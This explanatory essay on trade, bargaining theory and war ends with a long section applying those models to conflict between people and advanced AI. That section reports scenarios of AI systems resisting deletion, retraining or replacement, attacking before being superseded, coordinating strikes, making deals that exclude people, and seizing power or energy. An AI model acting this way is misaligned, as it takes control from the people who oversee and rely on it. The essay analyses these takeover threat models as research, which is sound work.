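A country that can buy the same goods elsewhere loses less by fighting one of its suppliers. Martin and colleagues therefore separated trade between two countries from their trade with the rest of the world. In their data for 1950 to 2000, two countries had fewer militarized disputes when they traded more with each other, and more disputes when they traded more with third countries.

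Thirty years of globalisation raised the estimated yearly risk of a dispute between countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart by about a fifth. The risk was 4.46% in 2000, and would have been 3.67% if their trade with each other and with third countries had stayed at 1970 levels. It would have been 4.81% if only their trade with each other had stayed at its 1970 level, and 3.41% if only their trade with third countries had. The effect of globalisation was very small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart.

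When Martin and colleagues followed the same pairs of countries over time, trade between the two was no longer linked to a lower risk of war, but trade with third countries was still linked to a higher one. They attribute the missing benefit to poor trade records for countries in conflict.

Thoenig has since built the idea into a model that gives the chance that two equally strong countries settle a dispute before it becomes a major war. If governments care only about economic losses, the chance is

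[(0.16 + 0.461B − 0.054M) / 0.163]²,

or 100% if the formula gives more than that. B is the share of spending on tradable goods that goes to the other country's products, added up for both countries, and M is the same for products from third countries. The 0.16 comes from assuming that war damages each economy by 8%. War makes the enemy's goods about 46% more expensive to trade, so B has a large positive effect. It makes goods from third countries only 2.6% more expensive, which is less than the damage to production at home. A country that imports more from third countries is therefore less exposed to the war, and M has a negative effect.

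| Pair, in 2018 | Spending on each other's goods (B) | Spending on third countries' goods (M) | Cost of war to each, as a share of consumption | Chance of settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece and Turkey | 2.3% | 93.3% | 6.0% and 6.1% | 54% |
| India and Pakistan | 0.8% | 45.2% | 6.8% and 7.1% | 73% |
| Russia and Ukraine | 7.3% | 65.5% | 6.9% and 8.9% | 94% |
| China and the United States | 8.6% | 37.8% | 7.9% and 10.0% | 100% |
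| France and Germany | 27.3% | 105.4% | 13.9% and 9.0% | 100% |

If India and Pakistan raised their spending on each other's goods from 0.8% to 5%, the formula would put their chance of settling a dispute at 95% instead of 73%. These figures are better for illustrating the argument than for forecasting. Russia invaded Ukraine four years after the model put their chance of settling at 94%, and the 100% for China and the United States leaves out political reasons they might fight.

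Researchers disagree about the effect of trade with third countries. Lee and Pyun, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019), studied 243,225 yearly observations of country pairs over the same fifty years and found that openness to the world as a whole also promotes peace, though less for neighbours than for distant countries. In research that Thoenig reviews, trade agreements made conflict less likely between members but more likely between members and outsiders, which gives some support to Martin and colleagues.

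The institutions that come with trade may matter as much as the trade. According to Thoenig, Vicard found that customs unions and common markets cut by about two thirds the chance that a dispute between members would become a war, after allowing for how much they traded. Simple free trade agreements had no similar effect. Customs unions and common markets bring officials together regularly, which may help governments judge one another's intentions.

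### Heavy trade before 1914

In 1913 Britain bought more German exports than any other country, and Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports. A year later Germany was at war with both. A 30% lower risk still allows for some wars between close trading partners, but a war this large needs more explanation.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders care more about the trade they expect in future than about current trade. Suppose a country gains 10 a year from trade and would lose 30 if its partners cut it off, because it no longer makes the goods it imports. If it thinks trade has a 90% chance of continuing, the relationship is worth 9 − 3 = 6. At 50%, it is worth 5 − 15 = −10. A dependent country that expects to lose access faces the same commitment problem as a declining power, so it has a reason to fight now.

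Copeland argues that German leaders feared rivals with large empires would shut them out of markets and raw materials. This fear is hard to separate from their fear of Russia's growing army, which would also explain why they preferred war sooner rather than later. German exports were growing quickly before the war, so any pessimism about trade was about the more distant future.

Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu instead point out that the crisis began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, in a part of Europe with weaker economic ties, and that alliances then drew in the powers with closer ties. Their account is consistent with the claim that trade helps two countries settle their own disputes, but it also means that trade between Britain and Germany could not keep them out of a war that started elsewhere.

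In Matthew Jackson and Stephen Nei's 2015 model of trade and alliances, no set of alliances formed purely for defence is both peaceful and stable. Alliances take resources to maintain, so states drop the ones they don't seem to need, which leaves some states open to attack. Trade gives allies another reason to stay together and makes them less inclined to attack each other. Jackson and Nei note that wars became much rarer after 1950, while trade grew and alliances became more numerous and lasted longer. Nuclear weapons spread over the same period, so the trend alone is weak evidence for the model. Before 1914, members of opposing alliances traded a great deal with each other.

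### When one side needs the trade more

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman described how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain influence over its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany bought 59% of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria bought about 1% of Germany's. Ending the trade would have hurt Bulgaria badly and Germany hardly at all.

In Thoenig's model, the side that would lose more from war makes concessions worth half the difference between the two losses. In 2018, war would have reduced Ukraine's consumption by 8.9% and Russia's by 6.9%, so Ukraine would have had to concede about 1% to keep the peace. In 1999, when Ukraine depended much more on Russian goods, it would have had to concede 4.6%. As Ukraine bought less from Russia, it needed to concede less, but the model's estimated chance of settling a dispute also fell. Peace based on unequal trade can be reliable because the weaker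 side keeps making concessions.

The roles of China and the United States reversed in a similar way. Until 2000, China had to make the concessions in the model. By 2018, Americans spent 7.5% of their tradable-goods budget on Chinese products, while the Chinese spent 1.1% of theirs on American products, and the United States would have had to concede about 1% of its consumption.

Threatening to stop trading differs from threatening to attack, because a country that loses a trading partner should at worst be back where it was before they traded. But if it has closed its own mines and factories in the meantime, it may be much worse off than if they had never traded, and it may concede a lot to avoid that.

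Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that this power often comes from controlling a central point in a network, which they call a chokepoint, rather than from the total volume of trade. Banks around the world send payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging company based in Belgium. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, under American and European pressure, and several Russian banks in 2022. A government with access to such a network can also use it to watch others, as the United States did after 2001 when it used SWIFT records to track terrorist financing.

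In April 2025 President Trump raised new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%. China responded with tariffs of 125% and began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, and within weeks a shortage had forced Ford to close a plant in Chicago for several days. The United States had imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, compared with about $440 billion of goods from China, so a measure of dependence based on the value of trade would give rare earths almost no weight.

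The United States and China reduced their tariffs in May 2025. In October China announced much broader export controls, and Trump threatened another 100% tariff. After Trump met President Xi at the end of the month, both sides suspended many of their newest measures for a year. Gao, Wang and Wang, researchers in China, find that tariffs remain the Trump administration's main tool in trade with China. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 with the heads of Apple, Boeing, Nvidia and Tesla, all of which need good relations with China. Wei (2026) still treated a longer truce as a possible result of the meeting.

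These disputes show that economic threats can force concessions from a very powerful state without fighting. They don't show that trade prevented a war, because both countries also have nuclear weapons. Such threats encourage each side to find other suppliers. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan reduced China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60%. Thoenig warns of a vicious circle in which countries trade less with rivals because they fear war, and war becomes more likely because they have less to lose.

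### Goods that an attacker can't replace or seize

Most of the better studies find that trade between two countries makes conflict between them less likely, but the effect is moderate. If two neighbours have a 2% yearly risk of a militarized dispute and doubling their trade cuts that risk by 30%, it falls to 1.4%, and their chance of at least one dispute in 20 years falls from 33% to 25%. Trade matters much less than whether two states are neighbours or include a major power, because such pairs are about twenty times as likely as others to have a dispute.

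The argument also assumes that the attacker would lose the benefits of trade by going to war. Martin and colleagues note that if the winner of a war could impose better terms of trade on the loser, more trade might make attacking more attractive. This is close to what happened in Bengal, where the East India Company eventually bought cloth with the Bengalis' own taxes.

Trade can also increase violence by making land more valuable. Thoenig describes a study of 27 developing countries by Amodio and colleagues. When rich countries lowered tariffs on particular crops, places well suited to those crops produced more but also had more political violence. Sonno similarly found more conflict in Africa where multinational companies had set up, especially in farming and other businesses that need a lot of land.

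Trade restrains both sides only if each would lose something it could neither replace nor seize. Trade between Japan and the United States in 1941 fell far short of that condition. The United States supplied about four fifths of Japan's oil and needed little from Japan in return. When it cut off the oil that summer to stop Japanese expansion, Japan's leaders saw another supply in the Dutch East Indies. They attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December, partly to keep it from interfering if they seized that supply, and controlled the Dutch oilfields by the following March.

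## Could people and advanced AI agree on a settlement and keep it?

Every war and trading relationship described so far had human beings on both sides. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that this matters less than people think. Barnett made the case in April 2024 in the comments on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong 2024), a post that shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Dung had argued that AI with the wrong goals would probably try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for a wide range of goals. Barnett's argument against this has four premises:

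1. War is wasteful and risky, so two sides that can communicate and are well enough informed usually do better by making a deal.
2. This does not depend on shared values. Simple economic models often assume that people care nothing about strangers, yet they rarely predict war as the normal outcome.
3. Wars between people are frequent but are not the default, and powerful groups don't constantly prey on weaker ones.
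4. AI systems with different goals would face the same choice between fighting and making a deal.

Barnett concludes that AI would usually compromise with people instead of attacking them.

The bargaining model supports the second premise, because its two sides prefer a settlement to a war even though neither cares about the other. The main exception is a side that values the other's suffering in itself, because it doesn't count all the destruction as a loss.

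Barnett also asks people to imagine genetically engineered humans, or human minds copied onto computers, who become far more powerful than everyone else. Most people expect them to trade and compromise. Those who worry about AI say this is because such beings would share human values, but Barnett replies that in the models, the losses from war keep the peace, rather than shared values. This fairly challenges anyone who accepts the models for enhanced humans and rejects them for AI, though hunches about imaginary beings are weak evidence of what enhanced humans or AI would do.

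There is less evidence for the models than Barnett suggests. Barnett calls them "our most well-tested models of war", but Gartzke and Poast complained that scholars had done little to test them systematically. The premise that war is rare is also weak, since 69% of crises over an existential threat led to serious clashes or war.

### Wei Dai's replies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, answered Barnett in the same comments. He first objected that researchers still disagree about what causes wars, so people have no strong reason to defer to their models. Researchers do disagree, with Gartzke stressing uncertainty and Powell commitment problems, though both accept that a deal better than war usually exists. Their disagreement matters because a forecast about AI depends on which obstacles to a deal are common and whether AI would make them worse.

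Dai then gave an example in which AI thinks it has a 99% chance of winning a war and people think they have a 50% chance. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, AI expects to get about 79% of the original total by fighting, and people expect to get 40%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no division satisfies both. A deal would be possible only if war destroyed at least about a third of what is at stake.

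Barnett agreed that human irrationality could cause such a war, and was willing to put the chance above 10%. But people are already irrational and mostly live in peace, so Barnett asked why replacing one irrational side with a more rational one would make war more likely. Dai answered that people can learn from a long record of wars with one another but have no such record with AI, so their beliefs about the odds could be wildly wrong. The AI's better judgment would not solve this problem, because even if it understood their mistake, people would offer it at most 0.6 and it would still expect 0.79 from fighting.

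Dai thought a third problem was more likely to cause war: the two sides might have no way of keeping the peace that both trust and that burdens them less than war would. People would have to believe that AI would not take everything from them once it was stronger. If they made peace without that assurance, Dai expected them to lose what they had, either all at once or gradually through theft, blackmail and persuasion. Dai compared them to landlords after a communist takeover, because they would consume much more than they produced. A gradual loss might never involve a war, so a count of wars would miss it.

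Dai also argued that empathy must contribute to the present peace. Barnett replied that people had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common, and suggested that wealth, trade, older populations and women's votes might explain the change. Both could be right, because if empathy has stayed the same since 1500, it can't explain why wars became rarer, but it might have prevented some wars in both periods.

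### AI of roughly human-level power

Goldstein developed these concerns in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War* (*AI & Society*, January 2026). Goldstein assumes that both sides mostly act rationally, but argues that they might still fight because they disagree about who would win, because their relative power changes too fast, or because they lack shared markers for limiting a war.

The argument covers only AI systems that can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with people's and have roughly as much power as people. Goldstein thinks much weaker systems would pose little risk. For much stronger ones, models of bargaining would be no more useful than they are for a person stepping on an anthill, because the stronger side's losses from fighting shrink towards nothing as the gap in power grows.

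Even systems within this range would have to cooperate to threaten a state. Goldstein imagines them going on strike at the companies that employ them, then pooling money and eventually paying for their own police. They might also start a civil war in a weak state. Barnett doubts that AI systems would unite this way. He argues that one could easily pick out a group of people who own more than 99% of the world's wealth and could rule everyone else if they united, but they don't rule, largely because they aren't coordinated. Dung replied that a single united agent with enough power and no concern for people would plausibly try to take control, and that the behavior of divided AI systems is harder to predict.

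AI may not stay at this level of power for long. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the recent acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year.

### Disagreement about who would win

Governments can estimate a rival's strength from its soldiers, weapons and past wars, but they have much less evidence for judging an AI's strength. Goldstein points out that nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. People and AI have never fought a war, much of the fighting might be digital, and germs that kill people would not harm computers.

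Measuring AI is also becoming harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* for the abilities that matter most to AI research. Part of the problem is cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that for a test of 50 new tasks that each take an expert 32 hours, having two people attempt every task for comparison would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the design of the tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which one more point always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature.

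The best answer is that uncertainty alone doesn't cause disagreement. Two sides with no idea who would win might both put the odds at fifty-fifty and settle easily. Goldstein considers this answer but gives reasons to expect their estimates to differ. AI and people may analyse the same evidence differently, and either may bluff. People who think AI can never be more than an obedient tool may also be certain that they would win. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, such people would offer AI at most a fifth of it, and an AI that put its own chance of winning above one in four would expect to do better by fighting.

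Like Japan before the war of 1904, an AI might be unable to prove its strength without losing it. For example, if it revealed a flaw that let it shut down a country's power grid, people would fix the flaw.

Goldstein suggests better tests, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AI. Openness has limits even between cooperating organisations. The AI company Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

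### A side that keeps getting stronger

Even if both sides could measure AI's power perfectly and agreed on how fast it was growing, a preventive war could still break out. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect rapid gains: AI improves fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI can help to improve AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's own help probably caused most of the speed-up. This supports the claim that AI can speed up its own progress, but getting better at research and coding tasks does not necessarily improve AI's chance of winning a war.

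As the declining side, people would have the usual reason to attack early, and an AI that foresaw this might attack first. Compromise is difficult because the two sides would probably be bargaining over power. For example, an AI might want the right to improve itself, while people might want an off switch. If people let it improve a little, it would be stronger in the next negotiation, just as Finland feared in 1939 that concessions would strengthen Stalin's position in later talks. If the AI accepted the switch, people could threaten to use it whenever they wanted something else.

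People could avoid the problem by preventing the power shift. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and how far AI systems can improve other AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Governments would make these promises to each other, so no one would have to trust an AI. But people would first have to solve a commitment problem among themselves, because each government would have to believe that its rivals weren't secretly continuing development.

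Barnett's reply to Dung suggests another answer. Inventing a gun doesn't make someone very powerful if other people have guns too. Similarly, if rival companies and governments control many AI systems that improve together, no single system gets far ahead of the rest. This makes a takeover by one AI less likely, but it protects people only if enough of the other systems have reason to defend them.

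### Limiting a war once it starts

Enemies often limit a war without signing an agreement. Goldstein takes this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that enemies tend to stop at obvious lines, such as a river, a coast or the first use of gas. Schelling called these focal points. Each side respects the line because it expects the other to do so.

Goldstein illustrates this with a game. If both sides observe limits in the war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one side observes limits, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side that thinks its opponent will observe limits with probability q expects 0.4q from doing the same, and 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) from fighting without limits. Observing limits is better only if q is above one half.

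People and AI might struggle to reach that level of confidence because they would have so little in common. States spare each other's civilians partly because both have civilians to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating parallels, for instance by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. Another idea, adapted from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a list that matches each human city with a computer cluster that people would destroy if AI systems destroyed the city.

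Focal points matter most when enemies can't discuss limits openly, but people and AI could presumably talk, and could name the hospitals and data centres that each side must leave alone. Talk alone would not be enough, because even a side that planned to fight without limits would promise whatever would make the other hold back. In this game, though, a side that expects restraint from its opponent gains nothing by breaking the limits, so the promises are easier to believe than a rising power's.

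A lack of limits also doesn't make war more likely to begin, because two sides that expected a total war would have more to lose and so more reason to settle. Goldstein's third cause is therefore mainly a reason to expect a war with AI to be worse if it happened.

### Promises that states cannot make

AI might also remove some obstacles to trust between states. Citizens can rely on contracts because a government punishes people who break them. The American states solved a similar problem by giving a federal government power over all of them, but the great powers have never all trusted one institution enough to give it such power. In theory, rival powers could design an AI together, check that it would follow an agreed set of rules, and give it control of enough weapons to enforce them.

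An AI could also let another AI examine its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Governments can't offer this kind of evidence, because a president can't let a rival examine his mind. Two AI systems could also train a successor together, or keep its weights where neither could change them alone.

These methods don't have to be perfect for a deal to be worth accepting. Suppose a deal would give people 30% of what is at stake if AI kept it and nothing if AI cheated, while fighting would give them 10% on average. People would expect to get more from the deal than from fighting if they thought the chance of cheating was below two thirds.

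Whether any of this would work is still speculative. Inspecting a system's weights doesn't by itself reveal what it will do, and one party could subtly sabotage a jointly trained successor. Any tool used to check a promise would also need to be checked. Fast progress would increase the pressure to make a deal but leave less time to build one that worked, and one side might gain a decisive advantage first. A deal that did hold could still be very unequal, because its terms would reflect each side's power when they agreed to it, and those terms might last indefinitely if the enforcer did.

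### How firm commitments can cause a fight

Goldstein worries that people and AI could not make believable promises to each other. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni finds that two AI systems might fight even if they could make such promises.

The model has two AI systems, Alice and Bob, that want the same resource. Before they bargain, each can bind itself to a program that sets its demand and what it does if they fail to agree. The program can depend on the other side's program. For example, Alice's might have her demand everything if it can be proved that Bob's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Bargaining begins once each knows the other's program. If Alice has committed to at least 50% and Bob to at least 70%, they can't agree, and each does what its program specifies for that case, which may mean fighting.

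Bob might take this risk because an early commitment can force the other side to concede. Suppose a fight would leave each of them with 20% on average. If Alice hasn't committed to anything when she learns that Bob insists on 70%, she does better to accept 30%. If she has already committed to half, they fight. Bob could get half in either case by asking for half, so demanding 70% gives him a higher expected share only if he thinks there is more than a 60% chance that Alice hasn't committed yet.

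Alice can protect herself by refusing to find out what Bob has committed to until she has made her own commitment. Bob then gains less from committing first, because his commitment can't influence hers. But Bob could do the same, and they might discover too late that their demands conflict.

This problem differs from those in Goldstein's paper. DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully believable and that neither side has private information of the kind Fearon described. But neither Alice nor Bob knows which commitments the other will make, or when. The ability to make firm commitments can therefore prevent some wars and cause others.

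Conditional commitments might reduce this danger. Each program could include a rule to renegotiate if the first demands are incompatible and the other program has a similar rule. In the example, Alice and Bob could divide the resource 45 to 55 instead of fighting. DiGiovanni suggests building AI systems that keep the original demand clearly separate from the renegotiation rule, which would make both easier to check.

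The model includes only two AI systems at a time, so neither has a reputation to protect with others. It also leaves out the choices of human developers, who might train their systems to cooperate. Both omissions could matter. The model can help people think about how AI systems might bargain, but it doesn't estimate how often they would fight.

### Promises to AI systems

People may also need to make promises that an AI can believe. An AI system can be the declining side in a power shift if its developer plans to replace it with a newer model. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of seizing something that yields 1 unit a year for ten years, but will have no chance once it is replaced next year. If fighting would destroy a tenth of the total, the expected value of an attack to the system is 2.7 units. Even if people gave it all of this year's yield, it would get only 1 unit.

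People could instead promise to spend 0.3 a year for ten years on whatever the system cares about. That would be worth 3 to the system and leave people with 7, more than the 6.3 they could expect from a fight. But after the first year, the system could not make them keep the promise.

Some writers therefore propose that developers find ways to make credible promises to AI systems. DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems might bargain over, among other things, payment for their labour and for commitments not to sabotage AI safety research. A developer could give the money to an outside trustee and publish the terms. A record of keeping such promises would also help, since later models could learn about it from their training data. Even so, a system might reasonably suspect that an offer was only a test, because developers control most of what it sees and often test models in invented situations.

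Legal rights could make promises easier to enforce. Goldstein, who has also written on this with Peter Salib, proposes letting AI systems own property and sign contracts, mainly so that they gain more from trading with people and lose more by fighting them. A system with these rights could also sue a developer that broke a promise. But governments could later withdraw the rights. If AI systems came to own most of the world's capital and had no say in politics, governments would be tempted to tax it away, and the systems might expect this. Goldstein suggests giving them citizenship or a democratic state of their own, in the hope that the peace between democracies would extend to AI. That is a large extrapolation from a pattern observed only among human governments.

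### When AI systems settle with each other

Two AI systems that can examine each other's weights may be able to make a deal that people can't check. Dai raised this problem with Barnett. Even if AI systems invented a reliable way to keep promises, people would still need to know it wasn't a trick. People could ask an AI they already trusted to check it, as governments may do anyway once AI runs much of their armed forces. That works only if at least one capable AI is on people's side, which they would have to establish without relying on that AI's word.

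A reliable peace among AI systems could also leave people out. Siam took no part in the talks behind the 1896 agreement between Britain and France, which helped it survive. Poland was also absent from the talks between Germany and the Soviet Union in 1939, and the resulting agreement led to Poland losing its independence.

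## What would people receive if fighting cost an advanced AI little?

Even a deal that included people, and that the AI always kept, could leave them with very little. Suppose again that two sides dispute a prize worth 1, but that an AI would win a war against people with probability 0.99 and the war would destroy only 1% of the prize. By fighting, the AI expects 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and people expect 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. People should therefore accept any share above 0.0099, and the AI should concede up to 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. A settlement in that range is better than war for both sides, but it leaves people with about 1% to 2% of a prize that they may own outright today.

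The most that people can get is 1 − p(1 − d), where p is the AI's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. This equals their own chance of winning (0.01) plus the AI's expected loss from destruction (0.0099), or 0.0199 in total. How much people would suffer in a war doesn't change this maximum, because people who dread war will settle for less and the AI has no reason to offer them more. Anything else the AI would lose by attacking raises the maximum. If it would also lose trade worth 0.05, it should concede up to 0.0699.

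Because the range is so narrow, a small misjudgment can prevent a settlement. If people thought they had a 3% chance of winning instead of 1%, they would demand at least 0.0297 of the prize, which is more than the AI would give. By contrast, when two sides are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, they can still settle even if one overestimates its chances by up to 25 percentage points.

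### What an attack might cost an AI

States lose soldiers and civilians in war. An AI with copies on many computers could lose most of the copies and restore them within hours, so battle losses might matter little to it, though how much it would mind losing one copy depends on its goals. But it would lose everything if people found and deleted every copy, whereas a defeated state usually survives in some form.

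An AI could lose much more from destroyed property, at least at first. AI systems run on specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of power, and people build and repair nearly all of this equipment. An AI that attacked before it could run power plants and chip factories by itself would cut off its own supplies. It would have less reason to hold back as robots took over the work.

People could try to keep fighting very harmful to an AI. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) mentions a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AI if it seized power. Crippling the production of advanced AI chips, for example, would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people. If such a system raised the share that war destroys from 1% to 10%, the most people could get would rise from 2% to nearly 11%. But the least they would accept would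 hardly change, so an AI that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer might still leave them with under 1%.

A president who wants a war needs soldiers, money and some public support. Armstrong's *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* points out that even if invading Britain were in America's interest, its elites and population would be very hard to persuade. Copies of a single AI system with the same goals might need no persuading. But systems from rival developers might refuse to join an attack, and some might warn people.

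Other states may also punish an invader, as they punished Iraq after it annexed Kuwait. Other AI systems with a reason to defend people could similarly punish an AI that attacked people, and could react as quickly as the attacker. Without such defenders, the attacker would have the advantage of speed and might take control before any government had decided how to respond.

Armstrong adds that most states can't plan very far ahead. If an attack uses up 50 units of resources and brings in 1 extra unit a year, a leader who expects ten years in office has no reason to order it, but an AI that plans for a thousand years does. The AI would also lose more if it were defeated, because it would miss out on a thousand years of peaceful gains.

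An attack would also end the AI's trade with people. How much that would cost depends on what people could still do for it.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't prevent seizure

Even a far more productive party can gain from trade because of comparative advantage, which Armstrong illustrates with a person and an AI that both make hamburgers and cat videos.

| Energy needed to make one | Hamburger | Cat video |
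|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The AI uses far less energy than the person to make either a hamburger or a video. But a video takes the AI as much energy as four hamburgers, while it takes the person only as much as one. Both therefore gain from trading at any rate between one and four hamburgers per video. If the person trades one video for two hamburgers, they use 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 needed to make the hamburgers themselves, and the AI uses 10 joules instead of the 20 needed to make the video.

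The AI saves 10 joules on each video this way. If it took the 10,000 joules that the person used, it could make 500 videos.

Suppose the person can make 100 videos a day and the world will end after one day. Trade would then save the AI 1,000 joules, and seizing the person's energy would gain it a million. If the AI lost only the trade when an attempt failed, it would do better to attempt the seizure whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand. Armstrong puts this threshold at one in fifty thousand, which seems to leave out most of the value of the trade. If the AI halved the energy it needed for both goods, the threshold would fall to one in two thousand.

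*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces the problem to an assumption in the original theory that a country can refuse to trade and be left in peace. The economist David Ricardo imagined England and Portugal each making cloth and wine. They could produce more in total by specialising, and because either could refuse, each would trade only if it did at least as well as it would alone.

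If a dictator of England conquered Portugal instead of trading with it, the dictator would still want each country to do the work it was relatively best at. Total output would rise as in Ricardo's theory, but the Portuguese would get only what the dictator chose to give them. Horses were in a similar position, since they never agreed to work for people and couldn't leave. Europe now has about 90% fewer horses than in 1890.

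The post is partly a comment on the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that the labour of Native Americans "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." It adds that a conqueror can sometimes take both the land and the labour.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humanity often say that people don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that the ants' weakness isn't the reason, because ants could do useful work such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects away from crops and looking for leaks inside walls. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day. If they accepted sugar, that would cost around $3, and Grace guesses that $5 would be enough to hire them. A colony of meat ants can carry off about 70 grams of meat a day, probably more than the weight of the crumbs on a small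 cafeteria's floor. People charge around $35 an hour for light cleaning, so the ants would probably be cheaper.

Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them. Even a simple offer, such as sparing ants that leave the house, would benefit both sides if ants could understand it. AI can talk to people, so she thinks the comparison with ants is misleading.

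Being able to communicate makes it easier to give orders and make threats, as well as to make offers. People can communicate with horses well enough to direct their work, but have used reins and fences to get it. Russian fur traders gave Aleut hunters orders and threatened them.

Ants also own almost nothing that people want. Grace notes that someone who attacked them would gain only some dirt and tiny mouthfuls of food. People own land, power plants and computers, so an AI could gain much more by attacking them. Even if people offered to spare ants that left, they wouldn't pay them more to go than it would cost to poison them.

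Grace also accepts that ants can do many things people can't, while AI will probably eventually be able to do everything people can. But AI could become very powerful before then, so people might keep some niche jobs for a while.

### Giving AI systems contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which corporations already have. Barnett (2024) shared an early draft of their paper in a forum post and wrote that it matched many of his own thoughts. The proposal, like Goldstein's argument about war, is meant for AI that is roughly as powerful as people.

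Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property, which the developer may delete or retrain at will. If the system's goals differ from the developer's, it has reason to expect deletion or retraining and to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this situation with invented payoffs.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

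Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

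A simple ban on deleting AI systems would work only in some cases. Suppose people could still make the AI work for them, but had to treat it well enough that obeying was worth 1,500 to it. If this left people with 3,500, the AI would obey, because fighting would get it only 1,000. Now suppose a one-sided attack destroys more, so that the attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, and people and the AI have only 3,999 to share if it obeys. The AI needs at least 1,000 to obey, and people need at least 3,000 to do as well as they would by leaving it alone. Salib and Goldstein point out that no division of 3,999 can satisfy both.

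Contracts could do better because trade adds value. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time. In the model, each trade brings each side 3 if both keep their word, while a side that cheats gets only 2 after paying damages. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But they can trade many times and attack only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

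Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only at very low discount rates. An endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth more than 5,000 in total only if each trade is valued less than 0.06% below the one before. With one trade a week, the discount rate would have to be below about 3% a year. Even without discounting, a chance of more than about 3% a year that trade will end would keep the expected total below 5,000.

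The model also treats an attacker as if it lost everything it had already earned from trade. In a three-round version, trade brings 4 a round and a one-sided attack brings a total of 10 whenever it happens, so trading throughout is better, with a total of 12. But if the attacker kept the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18. Past earnings give an AI no reason to hold back from attacking, so the argument depends on future trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the argument works only if the trade has no fixed end.

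Fear could also lead to war even when trade is worth more than an attack, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. If future trade is worth 5,001, a chance of just over 0.1% that the other side will attack is enough to make attacking the better choice. If it is worth 10,000, the chance has to exceed 83%. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting AI the rights before it becomes dangerous. People could still force it to work for them at that point, so granting the rights would be evidence that they intend to trade.

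The trade can last only if people remain useful to AI, which Salib and Goldstein think depends on what AI is short of. An AI short of chips might hire people to look after its servers and give them energy or medicines in return, but one short of energy would have less reason to hire anyone. A person's food contains about 10 million joules a day, so an AI that could do the same day's work with less energy would do better to do the work itself. They write that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark."

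They also argue that trade can become more valuable as AI becomes more capable, because each hour of computing that a human worker frees is then worth more. But this also raises the value of the computing that the AI could seize. Suppose that workers free 10 hours of computing a day, and that people own computers that could provide 1,000. If the AI becomes ten times as productive, both amounts are worth ten times as much to it, so seizing the computers is still worth a hundred times as much as hiring the workers.

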